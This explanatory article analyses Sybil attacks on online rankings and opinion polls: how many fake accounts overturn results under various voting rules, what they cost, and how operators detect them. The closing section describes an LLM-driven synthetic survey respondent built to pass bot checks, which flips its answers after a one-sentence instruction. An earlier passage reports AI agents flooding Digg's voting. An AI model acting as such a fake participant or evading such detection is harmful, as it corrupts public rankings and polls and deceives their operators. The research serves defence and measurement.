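# Sybil attacks on group rankings: how many fake participants change the result, and whether they can go unnoticed

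## What a Sybil attack on a group ranking is

In a Sybil attack, one actor uses many identities to gain more influence over a system than one participant should have. Websites that rank restaurants, news stories or software often use *crowdsourced preference aggregation*, which means they collect votes, ratings or comparisons from anyone who signs up and combine them into a single order using a fixed procedure called the *aggregation rule*. Such rankings are an obvious target because the rule counts accounts, and one person can open many.

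On Yelp, a directory of local businesses, customers rate restaurants from one to five stars. Other people use these ratings to choose where to eat, so a restaurant's owner has a reason to post fake reviews. Viswanath, Bashir and colleagues (2015), in *Strength in Numbers*, found a service that sold three Yelp reviews for $74.85. In March 2026, Digg, a site where users' votes decide which links rise to the top, cut its staff to a small core group. According to Singh (2026), in *Digg cuts jobs after facing AI bot surge*, chief executive Justin Mezzell said this was because the site had failed to find a place among established rivals and because a flood of AI agents and automated accounts had undermined its voting.

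The name dates from 2002, when John Douceur, a researcher at Microsoft, published *The Sybil Attack*. Brian Zill had suggested it to him, after the 1973 book *Sybil*, about a psychiatric patient with multiple personalities. (The patient, Shirley Mason, later admitted that she had faked them, according to WJCT's *Real 'Sybil' Admits Multiple Personalities Were Fake* (2011).)

Douceur was writing about peer-to-peer networks, where many computers store files for one another without a central server. Such a network keeps copies of a file on several machines so that one hostile machine can do little damage. The copies don't protect against a hostile machine that is posing as all of those machines under different names. Douceur therefore separates the *entity*, the machine or person, from the *identity*, the name it uses. Other members of the network see only identities.

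He showed that a large network has no practical way to keep identities and entities matched one to one without a central authority to vouch for strangers. A computer can test a stranger directly by demanding something that one machine could not do for two identities at once, such as solving a hard puzzle within a time limit. But the test has to be easy enough for the weakest honest machine, so an attacker with 100 times that machine's resources can pass as 100 participants. If the tests do not all run at the same moment, the attacker can take them one after another and create any number of identities. The alternative is to accept strangers on the word of existing members. But if the word of three members is enough, an attacker who gets three identities in can use them to vouch for any number of others.

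Unlike Douceur's network, a ranking website has a central authority, the company that runs it. Yelp, for example, could ask users for passports. But many sites ask only for an email address and a solved CAPTCHA (a small puzzle meant to be hard for software), because they want signing up to be easy. So for rankings, the impossibility proof matters less than how many identities an attacker needs and what each one costs.

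### Fake accounts, second-hand accounts and real people

A *fake participant*, or Sybil, is an attacker-controlled identity that counts as a separate participant. The attacker usually creates it for the purpose, but can also buy an existing one, whose history makes it harder to spot and much more expensive. Viswanath and colleagues looked at eight black-market services, where a Facebook account with no history cost $0.51, a four-year-old one $15, and one with 5,000 real and active friends $150. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) covers about 38,000 accounts for sale and reports median prices of $298 for Instagram and $755 for TikTok. Buyers at those prices are presumably paying for an audience, which does not help an attacker who only wants one more vote.

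A hijacked account belongs to a real person who has lost control of it. While the attacker controls it, it works as a fake participant, except that if the owner has already voted, the attacker may be able to change that vote instead of adding a new one.

*Coordinated participants* are real, separate people who vote to a shared plan, such as members of a fan club or diners who get a free dessert for giving five stars. They are not Sybils, so even a perfect identity check would let them all through. But they can have the same effect on the totals as Sybils, and it is often hard to tell from outside which of the two has happened. Viswanath and colleagues could not determine whether the reviews that Yelp had marked as suspicious came from invented reviewers or paid ones. Whether coordination is an abuse depends on the rules of the vote, and in elections, political parties coordinate openly.

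### Three rules for turning votes into a ranking

Under *plurality*, an option gets one point for each voter who puts it first. Whatever a ballot contains below first place has no effect.

The *Borda count* uses the whole ballot. An option gets one point for each option ranked below it, so with five options a ballot hands out 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and the highest total wins. This gives a dishonest ballot more leverage over a particular pair. Someone who wants B to overtake A can put B first and A last, whatever they think of the other three, and close the gap by four points at a stroke. Eleven such ballots overturn a lead of 40 points, where plurality would require 41. (The comparison flatters plurality a little, because honest Borda ballots also produce bigger leads.)

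The *Bradley-Terry model* suits cases where people compare two items at a time. It gives each item a score, and if A has score a and B has score b, the probability that A wins a comparison is

e^a / (e^a + e^b).

Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give each item a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring item about a 73% chance. The items are ranked by the scores that make the observed wins and losses most probable. With just two items, the difference a − b is the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's wins to B's wins. With many items, a loss to C lowers A's score and may put A below B, even if nobody compared A with B. An attacker therefore does not have to vote on the pair whose order they want to change.

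### Adding, replacing and deleting votes

Suppose 1,000 honest voters choose between A and B, and A wins by 520 to 480. The *margin*, the difference in votes, is 40. An attacker who wants B to win has three options.

| What the attacker does | Votes for A | Votes for B | Total | Votes affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 520 | 480 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Adds votes for B | 520 | 521 | 1,041 | 41 |
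| Turns votes for A into votes for B | 499 | 501 | 1,000 | 21 |
| Deletes votes for A | 479 | 480 | 959 | 41 |

A replaced vote counts double because A loses one and B gains one. For an even margin d, then, the attacker needs d + 1 additions, d + 1 deletions or d/2 + 1 replacements. (How d itself grows with the electorate depends on how evenly the honest voters split.)

Voting theorists have studied such interference as *control* since 1992, when Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick asked how hard it is to determine which voters to add or remove. *Insight into Voting Problem Complexity Using Randomized Classes* (2022) dates the study of replacement to 2015. In replacement, the attacker swaps some voters for the same number of others, so the number of voters stays the same. *How Many Vote Operations Are Needed to Manipulate a Voting System?* (Xia, 2012) puts all of these into one framework by treating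 each as an operation that changes the totals by a fixed amount.

Papers differ in how they count the votes needed to change a result. In his example with two options, Xia counts the votes needed to tie, which would be 40 here rather than 41. He defines *margin of victory* as the smallest number of existing votes that must be changed to alter the winner, which would be 21 here. Converting between 21 and 41 is easy only because there are two options. Instant-runoff voting eliminates the weakest option round by round and passes its votes on, and for that rule *Efficient Computation of Exact IRV Margins* (2015) needs separate calculations for added ballots and changed ballots.

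The three methods also differ in price, and adding is often very cheap. Sites that want more than an email address usually send a code by text message, and some sellers will receive that code for a fee. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) puts the price of one verification, averaged over a year, at $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $4.93 in Japan. At those rates, 41 fake participants cost about $11 in the United States and $202 in Japan. These totals are lower bounds because some purchases fail. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large provider's codes worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%.

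Such prices are possible partly because one phone number can serve several accounts. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) calculate the saving in *Identity Amortization*. If a number costs K and supports up to m accounts, and each account costs a further c, then g accounts cost g(K + c) when each has its own number. When accounts share numbers, the attacker needs only g/m numbers, rounded up, so the total is gc + K⌈g/m⌉. For 41 accounts at five to a number, the attacker buys nine numbers. At published phone-verification prices, an operator who assumes one number per account overestimates the attacker's cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3.

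Replacing a vote means taking over the vote of someone who already votes for A, by stealing the account or paying its owner. This takes half as many votes as adding new ones, so it is worthwhile only if one replacement costs less than about two additions. With American verifications at $0.26, two additions cost roughly 50 cents, and few people would sell a vote for that. Replacement becomes attractive where new accounts are expensive or do not count.

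The attacker would have to delete as many votes as they would otherwise add. Deletion also seems harder to arrange, since the attacker has to keep real supporters of A from voting or get their votes thrown out, for example by persuading the operator that those supporters are fake. An attacker can also combine methods. In the example, ten replacements and 21 additions would leave A with 510 votes and B with 511. *Multimode Control Attacks on Elections* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2010) analyses such combinations and shows that, for various voting rules, a computer can plan them efficiently.

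### A share of what?

The 41 added votes are 4.1% of the honest voters and 3.9% of everyone who voted. Both figures are correct, and studies of Sybil attacks use both, not always with a label. The *injected share* is the second one, fake participants divided by all participants, honest and fake together. If r is the number of fakes per honest participant and s the injected share, then

s = r / (1 + r) and r = s / (1 − s).

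Measuring fakes as a share of all participants or relative to the number of honest ones gives nearly the same figure for a small attack, but not for a large one. For example, if fakes make up a third of all participants, there are half as many fakes as honest participants. If there are a third as many fakes as honest participants, the fakes make up only a quarter of the total.

An attacker's share of the accounts can be much smaller than their share of the votes, because many account holders don't vote. Mohaisen and Kim (2013), in *The Sybil Attacks and Defenses*, write that fake identities equal to 1% of the honest users are enough to take over a recommendation system, because only about 1% of honest users vote even on very popular items. On a site with 100,000 honest users, that is 1,000 votes, so 1,001 fakes can outvote them even if all 1,000 agree. The attacker then holds about 1% of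 the accounts and just over half of the votes on that item.

Some studies count votes rather than voters, which matters when one account can vote many times. If each of h honest participants casts x votes and each of f fakes casts y, the fake share of the votes is fy / (fy + hx). If the 1,000 honest participants cast two votes each and the 41 fakes cast 20 each, the fakes are still 3.9% of the participants but cast 29% of the votes.

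### Catching fakes, and noticing that they were there

Suppose the attacker has added the 41 fakes, and the operator runs a detector over all 1,041 accounts. The detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of honest voters, so it flags about 37 fakes and 50 honest voters. A flagged honest voter is a *false positive*, and a missed fake is a *false negative* (there are about four). More than half of the 87 flagged accounts belong to real people because honest voters outnumber fakes by 24 to one, and 5% of the honest voters is more people than 90% of the fakes.

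How bad this is depends on what the operator does with the list. Banning everyone on it would remove 50 innocent people. If the operator only wants the right winner, discarding all 87 votes works fairly well, provided honest voters in both camps are wrongly flagged at the same rate. A then loses 26 honest votes and B loses 24, four fake votes for B remain, and A wins by about 494 to 460. The attacker would need about 380 fakes to beat this filter, since only about 38 of them would get through. Those 380 would be more than a quarter of all participants.

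But the errors may not fall evenly. Suppose the detector mostly flags new accounts and A's supporters are mostly newcomers. If all 50 false positives were votes for A, A would drop to 470 and lose to B's 480, even with no fake votes. By removing those real votes, the operator would have produced the same result as the deletion attack.

An operator can also detect tampering without being able to identify any of the fake accounts. Suppose 10% of honest voters have accounts less than a month old, and all 41 fakes do. The operator then sees 141 new accounts among 1,041 voters, but would expect about 104. That number typically varies by about ten by chance, so an excess of 37 is unlikely to be luck. However, 100 of the 141 new accounts are honest, so the operator can't tell which votes to remove. The excess is still a good reason to attach a warning to the result or have people investigate.

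Viswanath and colleagues built a tool called Stamper on this principle. It takes a measure of reputation, such as an account's number of friends, and compares its distribution among one business's reviewers with its distribution among reviewers of businesses believed to be clean. If the difference is large enough, Stamper raises a flag. Because an attacker can buy friends, Stamper can also compare the dates when accounts joined or built up their reputation, which only the site can alter.

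Stamper's reputation comparison was tested on 3,579 San Francisco businesses with more than 100 Yelp reviews each, using Yelp's own filter as the guide to which reviews were fake. Stamper flagged 72 of the 74 businesses where Yelp had filtered more than half of the reviews, 58 of the 82 where Yelp had filtered between 30% and 50%, and 161 of the 1,089 where Yelp had filtered between 10% and 30%. Below 10%, it flagged 68 of 2,280, or 3%, which is no higher than the rate at which it wrongly flagged clean businesses (3 of 54). An attack with an injected share of 3.9% would fall in this below-10% group.

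The calculation with new accounts looked more hopeful because it assumed that the operator knows exactly what an honest crowd looks like, which Yelp does not. Businesses attract different kinds of customers, so honest crowds vary, and Stamper's threshold has to allow for that. The Yelp figures are also less certain than they look, because Yelp acknowledges that its filter misses some fake reviews and removes some genuine ones. Strictly, the test measures how often Stamper agrees with Yelp.

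## A model with random voters: how many fakes are needed, and whether the head count reveals them

An attacker who adds votes needs one more fake than the margin, so the number of fakes needed grows as fast as the margin does. How fast the margin grows with the crowd depends on how honest voters choose. The simplest assumption is that each voter decides independently, at random, with the same fixed odds. This is only an approximation, since real voters read the same reviews and copy their friends, but it gives exact numbers. Under this model, the margin in a large crowd grows either with the square root of the number of voters or in proportion to that number.

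### An evenly split crowd

Suppose n honest voters each choose between A and B by tossing a fair coin. Each vote for A counts as +1 and each vote for B as −1. The sum, D, is A's lead, and the margin is the absolute value of D.

D averages zero but is rarely zero, and the average of D² measures how far from zero it usually falls. Expanding D² gives n terms in which a vote is multiplied by itself, each equal to 1. Every other term is the product of two different voters' ±1 votes, and these terms average zero because the voters decide independently. So D² averages n, and the standard deviation of D (the usual measure of spread) is √n.

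For large n, D follows the bell curve, whose average distance from the centre is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations. The typical margin is therefore

√(2n/π) ≈ 0.8√n.

That is about 8 votes among 100 honest voters, 80 among 10,000 and 800 among a million. When the number of honest voters grows a hundredfold, the attacker needs only ten times as many fakes. The number of fakes therefore falls from 8% of the number of honest voters (an injected share of 7.4%) when there are 100 to 0.08% when there are a million. At 26 cents for each American text-message verification, 800 fakes cost about $210.

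But the margin varies from one vote to the next, so an attacker who has to act before the count can't know how many fakes are needed. With a million honest voters, the attacker's chances of making B win are as follows.

| Fakes added for B | Chance that B wins | Chance of overturning a win for A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 100 | 54% | 8% |
| 500 | 69% | 38% |
| 800 | 79% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 68% |
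| 2,000 | 98% | 95% |

The first few hundred fakes each buy about the same improvement, and after 2,000 there is little left to buy. (The 800 fakes that match the average margin succeed against more than half of A's wins because a few lopsided votes pull the average up.)

### A steady lead

If each voter instead chooses A with probability 51% and B with probability 49%, A's expected lead is 2% of n, and its standard deviation is still about √n. With a million voters, A leads by about 20,000 votes, give or take 1,000, so the attacker needs roughly 20,000 fakes. With ten million voters, the attacker needs roughly 200,000, so the number of fakes stays near 2% of the number of real voters as n grows.

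| Honest voters | Typical margin, fair coins | Injected share | Typical margin, 2% lead | Injected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 7.4% | 8 | 7.5% |
| 10,000 | 80 | 0.8% | 202 | 2.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 798 | 0.08% | 20,000 | 2.0% |

With 100 voters the lead makes almost no difference, because the expected lead is only two votes and the scatter is ten. The two are equal when 0.02n = √n, which happens at 2,500 voters. In general, a lead of share s begins to exceed the scatter at about 1/s² voters, which is a million voters for a lead of 0.1%.

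A single result does not settle which law applies. In the vote that A won by 520 to 480, the margin was 40. Fair coins produce a margin at least that large about one time in five with 1,000 voters, and a steady lead of 4% produces it on average. If the site later grows to 100,000 voters, the attacker will need about 250 fakes in the first case and 4,000 in the second. (Researchers have tested the scaling on real votes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for chatbots.)

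### What changes with Borda ballots

With m options, a fake Borda ballot can close a gap of up to m − 1 points between A and B, while a fake plurality ballot can close a gap of only one point. But honest ballots also vary more under Borda, and we can calculate how much more if voters are random.

If honest voters rank m options in random order, the difference between A's and B's points on a single ballot averages zero, and its square averages m(m + 1)/6, which is 5 for five options. Over 10,000 ballots, the gap between A and B has a standard deviation of √50,000, or 224 points, and an average size of about 178 points. Each fake shifts the gap by four points, so if A leads by that average amount, the attacker needs about 45 fakes to put B ahead.

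Under plurality, only two fifths of these voters put A or B first, so the gap has a standard deviation of √4,000, or 63 votes, and a typical size of about 50. The attacker needs 50 fakes. The earlier comparison gave both rules the same 40-point lead, which took 11 Borda ballots or 41 plurality votes to overturn. With random voters, most of that difference disappears. With three options, the attacker needs 56 fakes under Borda and 65 under plurality. With ten, the numbers are 38 and 36, so Borda takes slightly more fakes to attack. Pritchard and Wilson (2009), who studied how many real voters a manipulator must recruit, likewise found that scoring methods compare quite differently with five or six options than with three or four.

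B can pass A and still lose, since C may be ahead of both. If the fakes have to keep every rival below B, they divide the last places among the rivals, and each fake ballot then gains B an average of m/2 points on each rival. With five options, that is 2.5 points instead of 4, so the attack needs up to 60% more fakes, but the number still grows with √n.

### From two options to almost any voting rule

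The square-root threshold dates from the 1970s. According to *The Impact of a Coalition* (Xia, 2022), Pazner and Wesley proved that under plurality with uniformly random ballots, a single voter's chance of manipulating the result shrinks to zero as the number of voters, n, grows. They noted that the same holds for coalitions of n^α voters with α below one half. Peleg extended this to a wider class of rules that includes Borda, and to any coalition that grows more slowly than √n.

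Computer scientists later reached the threshold while studying a different question. They had hoped that some voting rules would be safe because a computer would take too long to find a successful manipulation. In *Average-Case Tractability of Manipulation in Voting via the Fraction of Manipulators*, Procaccia and Rosenschein (2007) found that the number of attackers is usually enough to determine whether manipulation can succeed, without that computation.

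In the set-up, a coalition adds ballots to those of n honest voters, as Sybils do. The rule can be any *scoring rule*, which gives fixed points for each place on a ballot, as plurality and Borda do. The proof first bounds the effect of the added ballots. Under Borda with m options, f added ballots close a gap of at most (m − 1)f points, so the coalition cannot change the winner if the leader is further ahead than that. With honest votes alone, the gap between two options varies over a range of order √n. The chance that it lands between 0 and (m − 1)f is at most some constant times f/√n, which shrinks to zero as n grows if f grows more slowly than √n. The theorem requires a fixed number of options, independent voters, and at least a little randomness in how each voter scores each pair of options. Voters can differ in how likely they are to cast each ballot.

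For coalitions that grow faster than √n but still become a vanishing share of the crowd, Procaccia and Rosenschein also assume that all voters have the same odds. If two or more options tie for the highest expected score, the coalition can almost always choose which of them wins, but cannot elect anyone else. If one option alone has the highest expected score, the coalition almost always fails. Later summaries tend to omit this second case. Walsh (2009), in *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?*, reports only that the chance of success tends to 1 above √n, which is true when options tie for the highest expected score but not when one leads alone.

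In *Generalized scoring rules and the frequency of coalitional manipulability*, Xia and Conitzer (2008) extended the square-root threshold to a far larger class of voting rules. Under a *generalized scoring rule*, each ballot produces a list of numbers, the operator adds up the lists, and the outcome depends only on the order of the totals. Nearly every rule in common use is of this kind, including instant-runoff voting. They showed that a coalition of n^p members in a crowd of n, with p below one half, succeeds with probability at most a constant times n^(p − 1/2). At p = 0.4, which means about 250 attackers in a crowd of a million, this bound falls so slowly that the crowd has to grow a thousandfold to halve it.

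Xia's 2012 framework treats adding, deleting and replacing votes alike. He proved that the number of operations an attacker needs almost always falls into one of four classes: zero, the order of √n, the order of n, or infinity. It is zero when the attacker's favourite has already won, and infinity when no number of operations can achieve the goal. A Sybil attacker who can write any ballot can ignore the last class, because enough fakes will outweigh the honest votes under any common rule. The theorem covers generalized scoring rules and assumes that voters draw their ballots independently from the same distribution. Xia acknowledges that he does not know how many voters there must be before the pattern holds, or which class is the most common.

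He also gives a rule that breaks the pattern. Under it, B beats A only with a lead of at least n^γ votes, for some γ between one half and one. With γ = 0.75 and a million coin-tossing voters, B needs a lead of about 31,600, so an attacker has to bring roughly that many fakes instead of 800. The price is that B also loses after an honest lead of 30,000. (Xia calls such rules artificial, but theorists have since designed voting rules with formal guarantees against fakes.)

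### How gradual the threshold is

For coalitions of about √n members, the early theorems gave no answer. Walsh filled the gap with simulations of the *veto* rule, under which each voter votes against one option and the option with the fewest vetoes wins. In each simulated election, n voters had vetoed one of three options at random, and k additional voters then tried to elect a particular one. Votes carried random weights, and Walsh ran 10,000 elections for every point on the curve. The chance of success fitted the formula

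1 − (2/3)e^(−k/√n).

With no attackers, the chosen option wins one third of the time. This rises to about 75% when k equals √n and to 91% when k equals 2√n. Changing the distribution of the weights made no visible difference. For instant-runoff voting, Walsh (2010) found in *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* that about √n attackers who all cast the same ballot succeed roughly half the time. Those elections had as many options as honest voters, unlike a typical poll.

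Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2012), in *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*, proved that under every generalized scoring rule, the chance that a coalition of c√n voters succeeds rises smoothly towards one as c increases from zero. The coalition's members are existing voters who change their ballots, so the theorem is about replacement. It assumes that voters choose their rankings independently and with the same probabilities, that every possible ranking has some minimum probability, and that every option keeps some minimum chance of winning however large the crowd. The last condition excludes cases where one option has a steady lead.

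They also give an explicit value of c that is large enough for a coalition to elect anyone it likes, with any chosen probability, under any rule that treats voters equally. For two options, fair coins and a 95% chance of success, their formula gives about 115, but simple majority voting requires only about 2. In a vote of a million people, the formula therefore gives about 115,000 colluding voters when about 2,000 are enough. The formula was not meant for estimating the size of a real attack and is no use for it, but the gap is a good reason to be careful with phrases like "of the order of √n".

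In *The Impact of a Coalition*, Xia showed that for plurality, Borda, instant-runoff and several other rules, the chance that some coalition of f voters can change the winner is of the order of f/√n until it levels off. Below the threshold, each additional attacker therefore adds about the same amount to that chance, as in the first rows of the coin-toss table. In Xia's model, an adversary picks the odds for each voter from a permitted set, and the voters then draw their ballots independently. This result requires that the permitted odds can average out to a tie between the options in question. If they can't, the chance of success is exponentially small until the coalition reaches a fixed share of the crowd, as in the steady-lead case. Xia's main text covers real voters who change their ballots, and an appendix extends the results to added and deleted votes.

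Lifting the last-placed option to the top is much harder than just changing the winner. For real voters who misreport under Borda, plurality and most other scoring rules, Xia estimates the chance of lifting it to be on the order of (f/√n)^(m − 1). With m = 5 options and a coalition of f = √n/10 voters, that is 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 10 for changing the winner at all. These figures leave out constant factors, which Xia warns may be very large when there are many options.

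The assumption that voters are independent may matter more than any of this. Suppose a million voters belong to 10,000 groups of 100, and each group votes as a block on a single coin toss. The typical margin is then 8,000 instead of 800. Theorists also use a model in which every possible tally is equally likely. With two options, the average margin in that model is half the electorate, so an attacker facing a million voters needs about 500,000 fakes. Xia cites the view that this model and the one with evenly random ballots are both poor proxies for real electorates. That view is easy to accept, since the two models differ by a factor of more than 600 on the number of fakes needed.

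### Fakes compared with voters who misreport

For the square-root law, it matters little whether the attacker adds fakes or persuades real people to change their ballots, because a changed vote is worth about two added ones. The difference matters much more when comparing voting rules. With two options, every common rule is immune to misreporting by people who prefer B, because they already vote for B, but 41 fakes voting for B still overturn a 40-vote lead for A.

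*Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (Durand, 2026) compares how well voting rules resist misreporting alone, without fake voters. A vote counts as manipulable if some group of real voters, of any size, could change their ballots and get a winner they all prefer. In Durand's model, each voter adopts the same reference ranking with probability θ, called the *concentration*, and otherwise ranks the options at random. Each rule has a critical concentration. With many voters, manipulation is almost always possible below it and almost never possible above it, so rules with a lower critical concentration are more resistant.

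The critical value is (m − 2)/(3m − 2) for plurality and (m − 2)/(m + 1) for Borda. As the number of options grows, plurality's value rises towards one third and Borda's towards one. For instant-runoff voting the critical value is zero, so even a slight shared preference protects the result. It is 1/7 for a group of rules that includes *maximin*, which scores each option by its support in its worst head-to-head contest and elects the option with the highest score. For the veto rule it is one, so no amount of agreement short of unanimity protects the result.

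The same model can also be used to count fakes, which Durand does not do. With a million honest voters, five options and a concentration of 10%, about 100,000 voters rank A first, B second, C third, D fourth and E last, and the other 900,000 rank at random. The right-hand column below gives the calculated number of fakes needed to elect B.

| Rule | Critical concentration, five options (Durand) | Fakes needed to elect B at 10% concentration |
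|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff | 0% | about 100,000 |
| Maximin | 14% | about 100,000 |
| Plurality | 23% | about 100,000 |
| Borda | 50% | about 25,000 |
| Veto | 100% | about 700 |

Under plurality, A leads B by 100,000 first places, and each fake reduces that lead by one. Under instant-runoff voting, A has 100,000 more first places than any remaining rival in every round, so fewer than 100,000 fakes cannot eliminate A. Under maximin, B's worst contest is the one against A, and B's score there is 100,000 lower than A's. Under Borda, the reference ranking gives A one point more than B, which adds up to a lead of 100,000 points. Each fake ballot reduces that lead by four.

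Under the veto rule, the 100,000 like-minded voters all vote against E, so their votes don't separate A from B, C or D. Only random variation separates those four, so the number of fakes the attacker needs again follows the square-root law.

Instant-runoff voting is the most resistant of these rules to misreporting, but in this example it is no better than plurality against fakes. This is because a voter who misreports to help B must already prefer B to A, so their honest ballot already gives B most of the help they can give, whereas a fake adds new support. Borda and veto do badly against both misreporting and fakes.

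Durand checked the predictions about misreporting against two collections of real preferences. One contains 2,243 sets of film ratings from Netflix, and the other 162 political elections compiled by FairVote, with several copies of each, randomly perturbed to break ties in the ratings and fill in incomplete ballots. With five options, the order of the rules from most to least resistant closely matched the model in both collections, apart from two less common rules. Instant-runoff voting was manipulable in fewer than 12% of the Netflix cases, regardless of the number of options. These results are good evidence of how the rules compare when real people collude, but they have little bearing on how the rules compare when one person opens 100,000 accounts.

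### Does turnout give the attack away?

Fake voters raise the total number of voters, which any operator can see. How suspicious the rise looks depends on how well the operator can predict honest turnout. The figures below are calculated from assumed levels of variation in turnout, not from any site's records.

Suppose a site expects a million honest voters from a much larger public in which each person decides independently whether to take part. Turnout then has a standard deviation of about √1,000,000, or 1,000. If voters choose by coin toss, it takes about 800 fakes to match the typical margin. They raise the total by 0.8 standard deviations, which is within the ordinary variation in turnout. Overcoming a steady 2% lead takes about 20,000 fakes, which raise the total by 20 standard deviations, an increase that chance would almost never produce.

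It is unrealistic to assume that people decide independently whether to vote, just as it was for how they vote, because news coverage, holidays and a link from a popular page influence many people at once. If turnout normally has a standard deviation of 5%, or 50,000 people, both attacks are hidden. An operator who raises an alarm whenever turnout is more than two standard deviations above the forecast would get a false alarm in 2.3% of clean votes.

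| Fakes | Normal variation in turnout | Size of the excess | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1,000 | 0.8 standard deviations | 12% |
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 20 standard deviations | practically 100% |
| 800 | 50,000 | 0.016 standard deviations | 2.4% |
| 20,000 | 50,000 | 0.4 standard deviations | 5.5% |

A larger crowd does not make the smaller attack easier for the operator to detect. The number of fakes and the scatter in turnout both grow with √n, so the excess is 0.8 standard deviations whether there are 100 voters or a million. If the fakes have to overcome a steady 2% lead, a larger crowd makes them much easier to detect, as long as people turn out independently. The excess is then 2 standard deviations at 10,000 voters and 20 at a million. But if turnout has a standard deviation of 5% at every crowd size, the excess is always 0.4 standard deviations, and a larger crowd no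 longer helps. To notice 20,000 extra voters in a million at the two-standard-deviation level, the operator has to forecast turnout to within about 1%.

An attacker who cannot see the running totals has to take more risk. In the evenly split vote, with turnout at its steadiest, 1,000 fakes give B an 84% chance of winning and set off the alarm 16% of the time. With 2,000 fakes, B's chance rises to 98%, but the alarm goes off half the time. If the site publishes a live count, the attacker can wait and add only as many fakes as the margin requires.

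Counting votes by the hour would catch a careless attacker. A million votes over a week come to about 5,950 an hour, with a standard deviation of 77 if people arrive independently and at a constant rate. If all 800 fakes vote within one hour, they raise that hour's count by about ten standard deviations. Spread evenly over the week, they add fewer than five votes an hour, and the operator is left with the weekly total, which they raise by only 0.8 standard deviations.

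The earlier test for an excess of new accounts works better than a count of voters. Suppose there are a million honest voters, a tenth of them on new accounts, and 800 fakes, all on new accounts. The operator then sees 720 more new accounts than a 10% share would predict, which is 2.4 times the standard deviation of 300. A busy week does not hide this excess, because the test compares the number of new accounts with a share of the actual turnout. But if the honest share is 10.1% that week, honest voters alone produce an excess of 1,000 new accounts, which is more than the number of fakes.

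None of these counts reveals an attacker who replaces votes. Someone who takes over 401 existing accounts and moves their votes from A to B overturns A's lead of 800 without changing the number of voters or the age of their accounts.

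## Opinion polls: a few dozen synthetic respondents

A pre-election poll usually samples one or two thousand people to estimate how millions will vote, so an attacker who wants to change its result only has to overcome the lead within the sample. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, calculated how many fake respondents that would take. He also built a *synthetic respondent*, a program that uses a large language model to fill in online surveys as if it were a person, and tested it against the checks that survey companies use to keep bots out.

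### One poll worked out by hand

Westwood analyzed seven national polls from the final week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, averaging 1,599 respondents each. Depending on the poll, adding 10 to 52 responses would have reversed which candidate led, and adding 55 to 97 would have given the other candidate a lead larger than the poll's margin of error. The individual polls appear only in the article's supplement, but anyone can repeat the calculation from published results.

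The Marist Poll of 31 October to 2 November had 1,297 likely voters, of whom 51% chose Kamala Harris and 47% Donald Trump. A 4-point lead among 1,297 people is 51.9 people, so 52 fakes who all choose Trump put him ahead, at an injected share of 3.9%. (Published percentages are rounded, so the real lead could be anywhere from 39 to 65 people.)

The *margin of error* is the distance from the true figure within which 95% of samples should fall. Marist put it at 3.5 points. Changing Harris +4 to Trump +3.5 moves the lead by 7.5 points, and 7.5% of 1,297 respondents is 97 people. The upper limits of Westwood's two ranges are 52 and 97, so the Marist poll was probably one of his seven.

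The figure of 97 is somewhat too low because the fakes also enlarge the sample, which raises the number needed to 101. More importantly, a published margin of error applies to one candidate's share. The error on a lead is about twice as large, because a sample with too many Harris voters usually has too few Trump voters. The attacker would need about 150 fakes, or a tenth of the enlarged sample, to give Trump a lead outside that wider margin.

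Other polls from the same week show how the number depends on the sample and the lead.

| Poll | Respondents | Lead | Fakes needed to reverse it | Injected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos | 973 | Harris +2 | 20 | 2.0% |
| AtlasIntel | 2,463 | Trump +1 | 25 | 1.0% |
| Marist | 1,297 | Harris +4 | 52 | 3.9% |
| Morning Consult | 8,918 | Harris +2 | 179 | 2.0% |

About 155 million people voted in the election itself, and Trump won by 1.5 points, or about 2.3 million votes. In a sample of 1,600, the same lead is 24 people. Pollsters can use such small samples because sampling error depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the country, which also helps an attacker. Morning Consult and Reuters/Ipsos both showed a 2-point lead, but Morning Consult's sample was nine times as large, so changing its result would have taken nine times as many fakes. Westwood estimates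 that a response costs five cents to produce, so 179 fakes would cost about $9.

Chance alone can produce leads of this size. In the coin-toss model, the typical margin among 1,600 people is about 32, near the middle of Westwood's first range.

### Hidden in ordinary polling error

National presidential polls in 2024 missed the final margin by 2.6 points on average, according to the American Association for Public Opinion Research's *Task Force on 2024 Pre Election Polling Report Executive Summary* (2025). In a sample of 1,600, that is about 42 people. An attack with 42 fakes would therefore shift the margin no more than a typical honest poll misses it, and the election result would not expose the attack. 2024 was also a good year for polls, with an average error across all types of contest of 3.3 points, down from 5.3 in 2020.

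Averages of many polls are harder to move. Westwood simulated an attacker who gets into five polls out of ten, each with a sample of 1,500, and found that fewer than 30 fakes in each of the five were enough to turn a narrow lead in the average into a statistical tie. Thirty fakes shift one poll by about 2 points, so adding them to half of the polls shifts the average by about 1 point. On the eve of the 2024 election, the main polling averages ranged from a tie to Harris +1.2, so 150 fakes placed this way could have erased most or all of her lead. Trump won by 1.5 points, so the corrupted averages would have been closer to the result than the real ones, and a review of the polls' accuracy would have given no reason for suspicion.

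Polls on other subjects may have no average to check them against if only one company has asked the public the question that year. Westwood's agent named China as America's main military rival 86% of the time, but only 12% of the time after a one-sentence instruction in China's favour.

### What weighting does to a fake

Pollsters rarely count every response equally. If young adults make up 10% of the electorate but only 5% of the sample, the pollster gives each of them double weight. A fake respondent who claims to be young gets the same weight. But the group's total weight stays at 10%, so each additional fake lowers the weight of everyone in the group.

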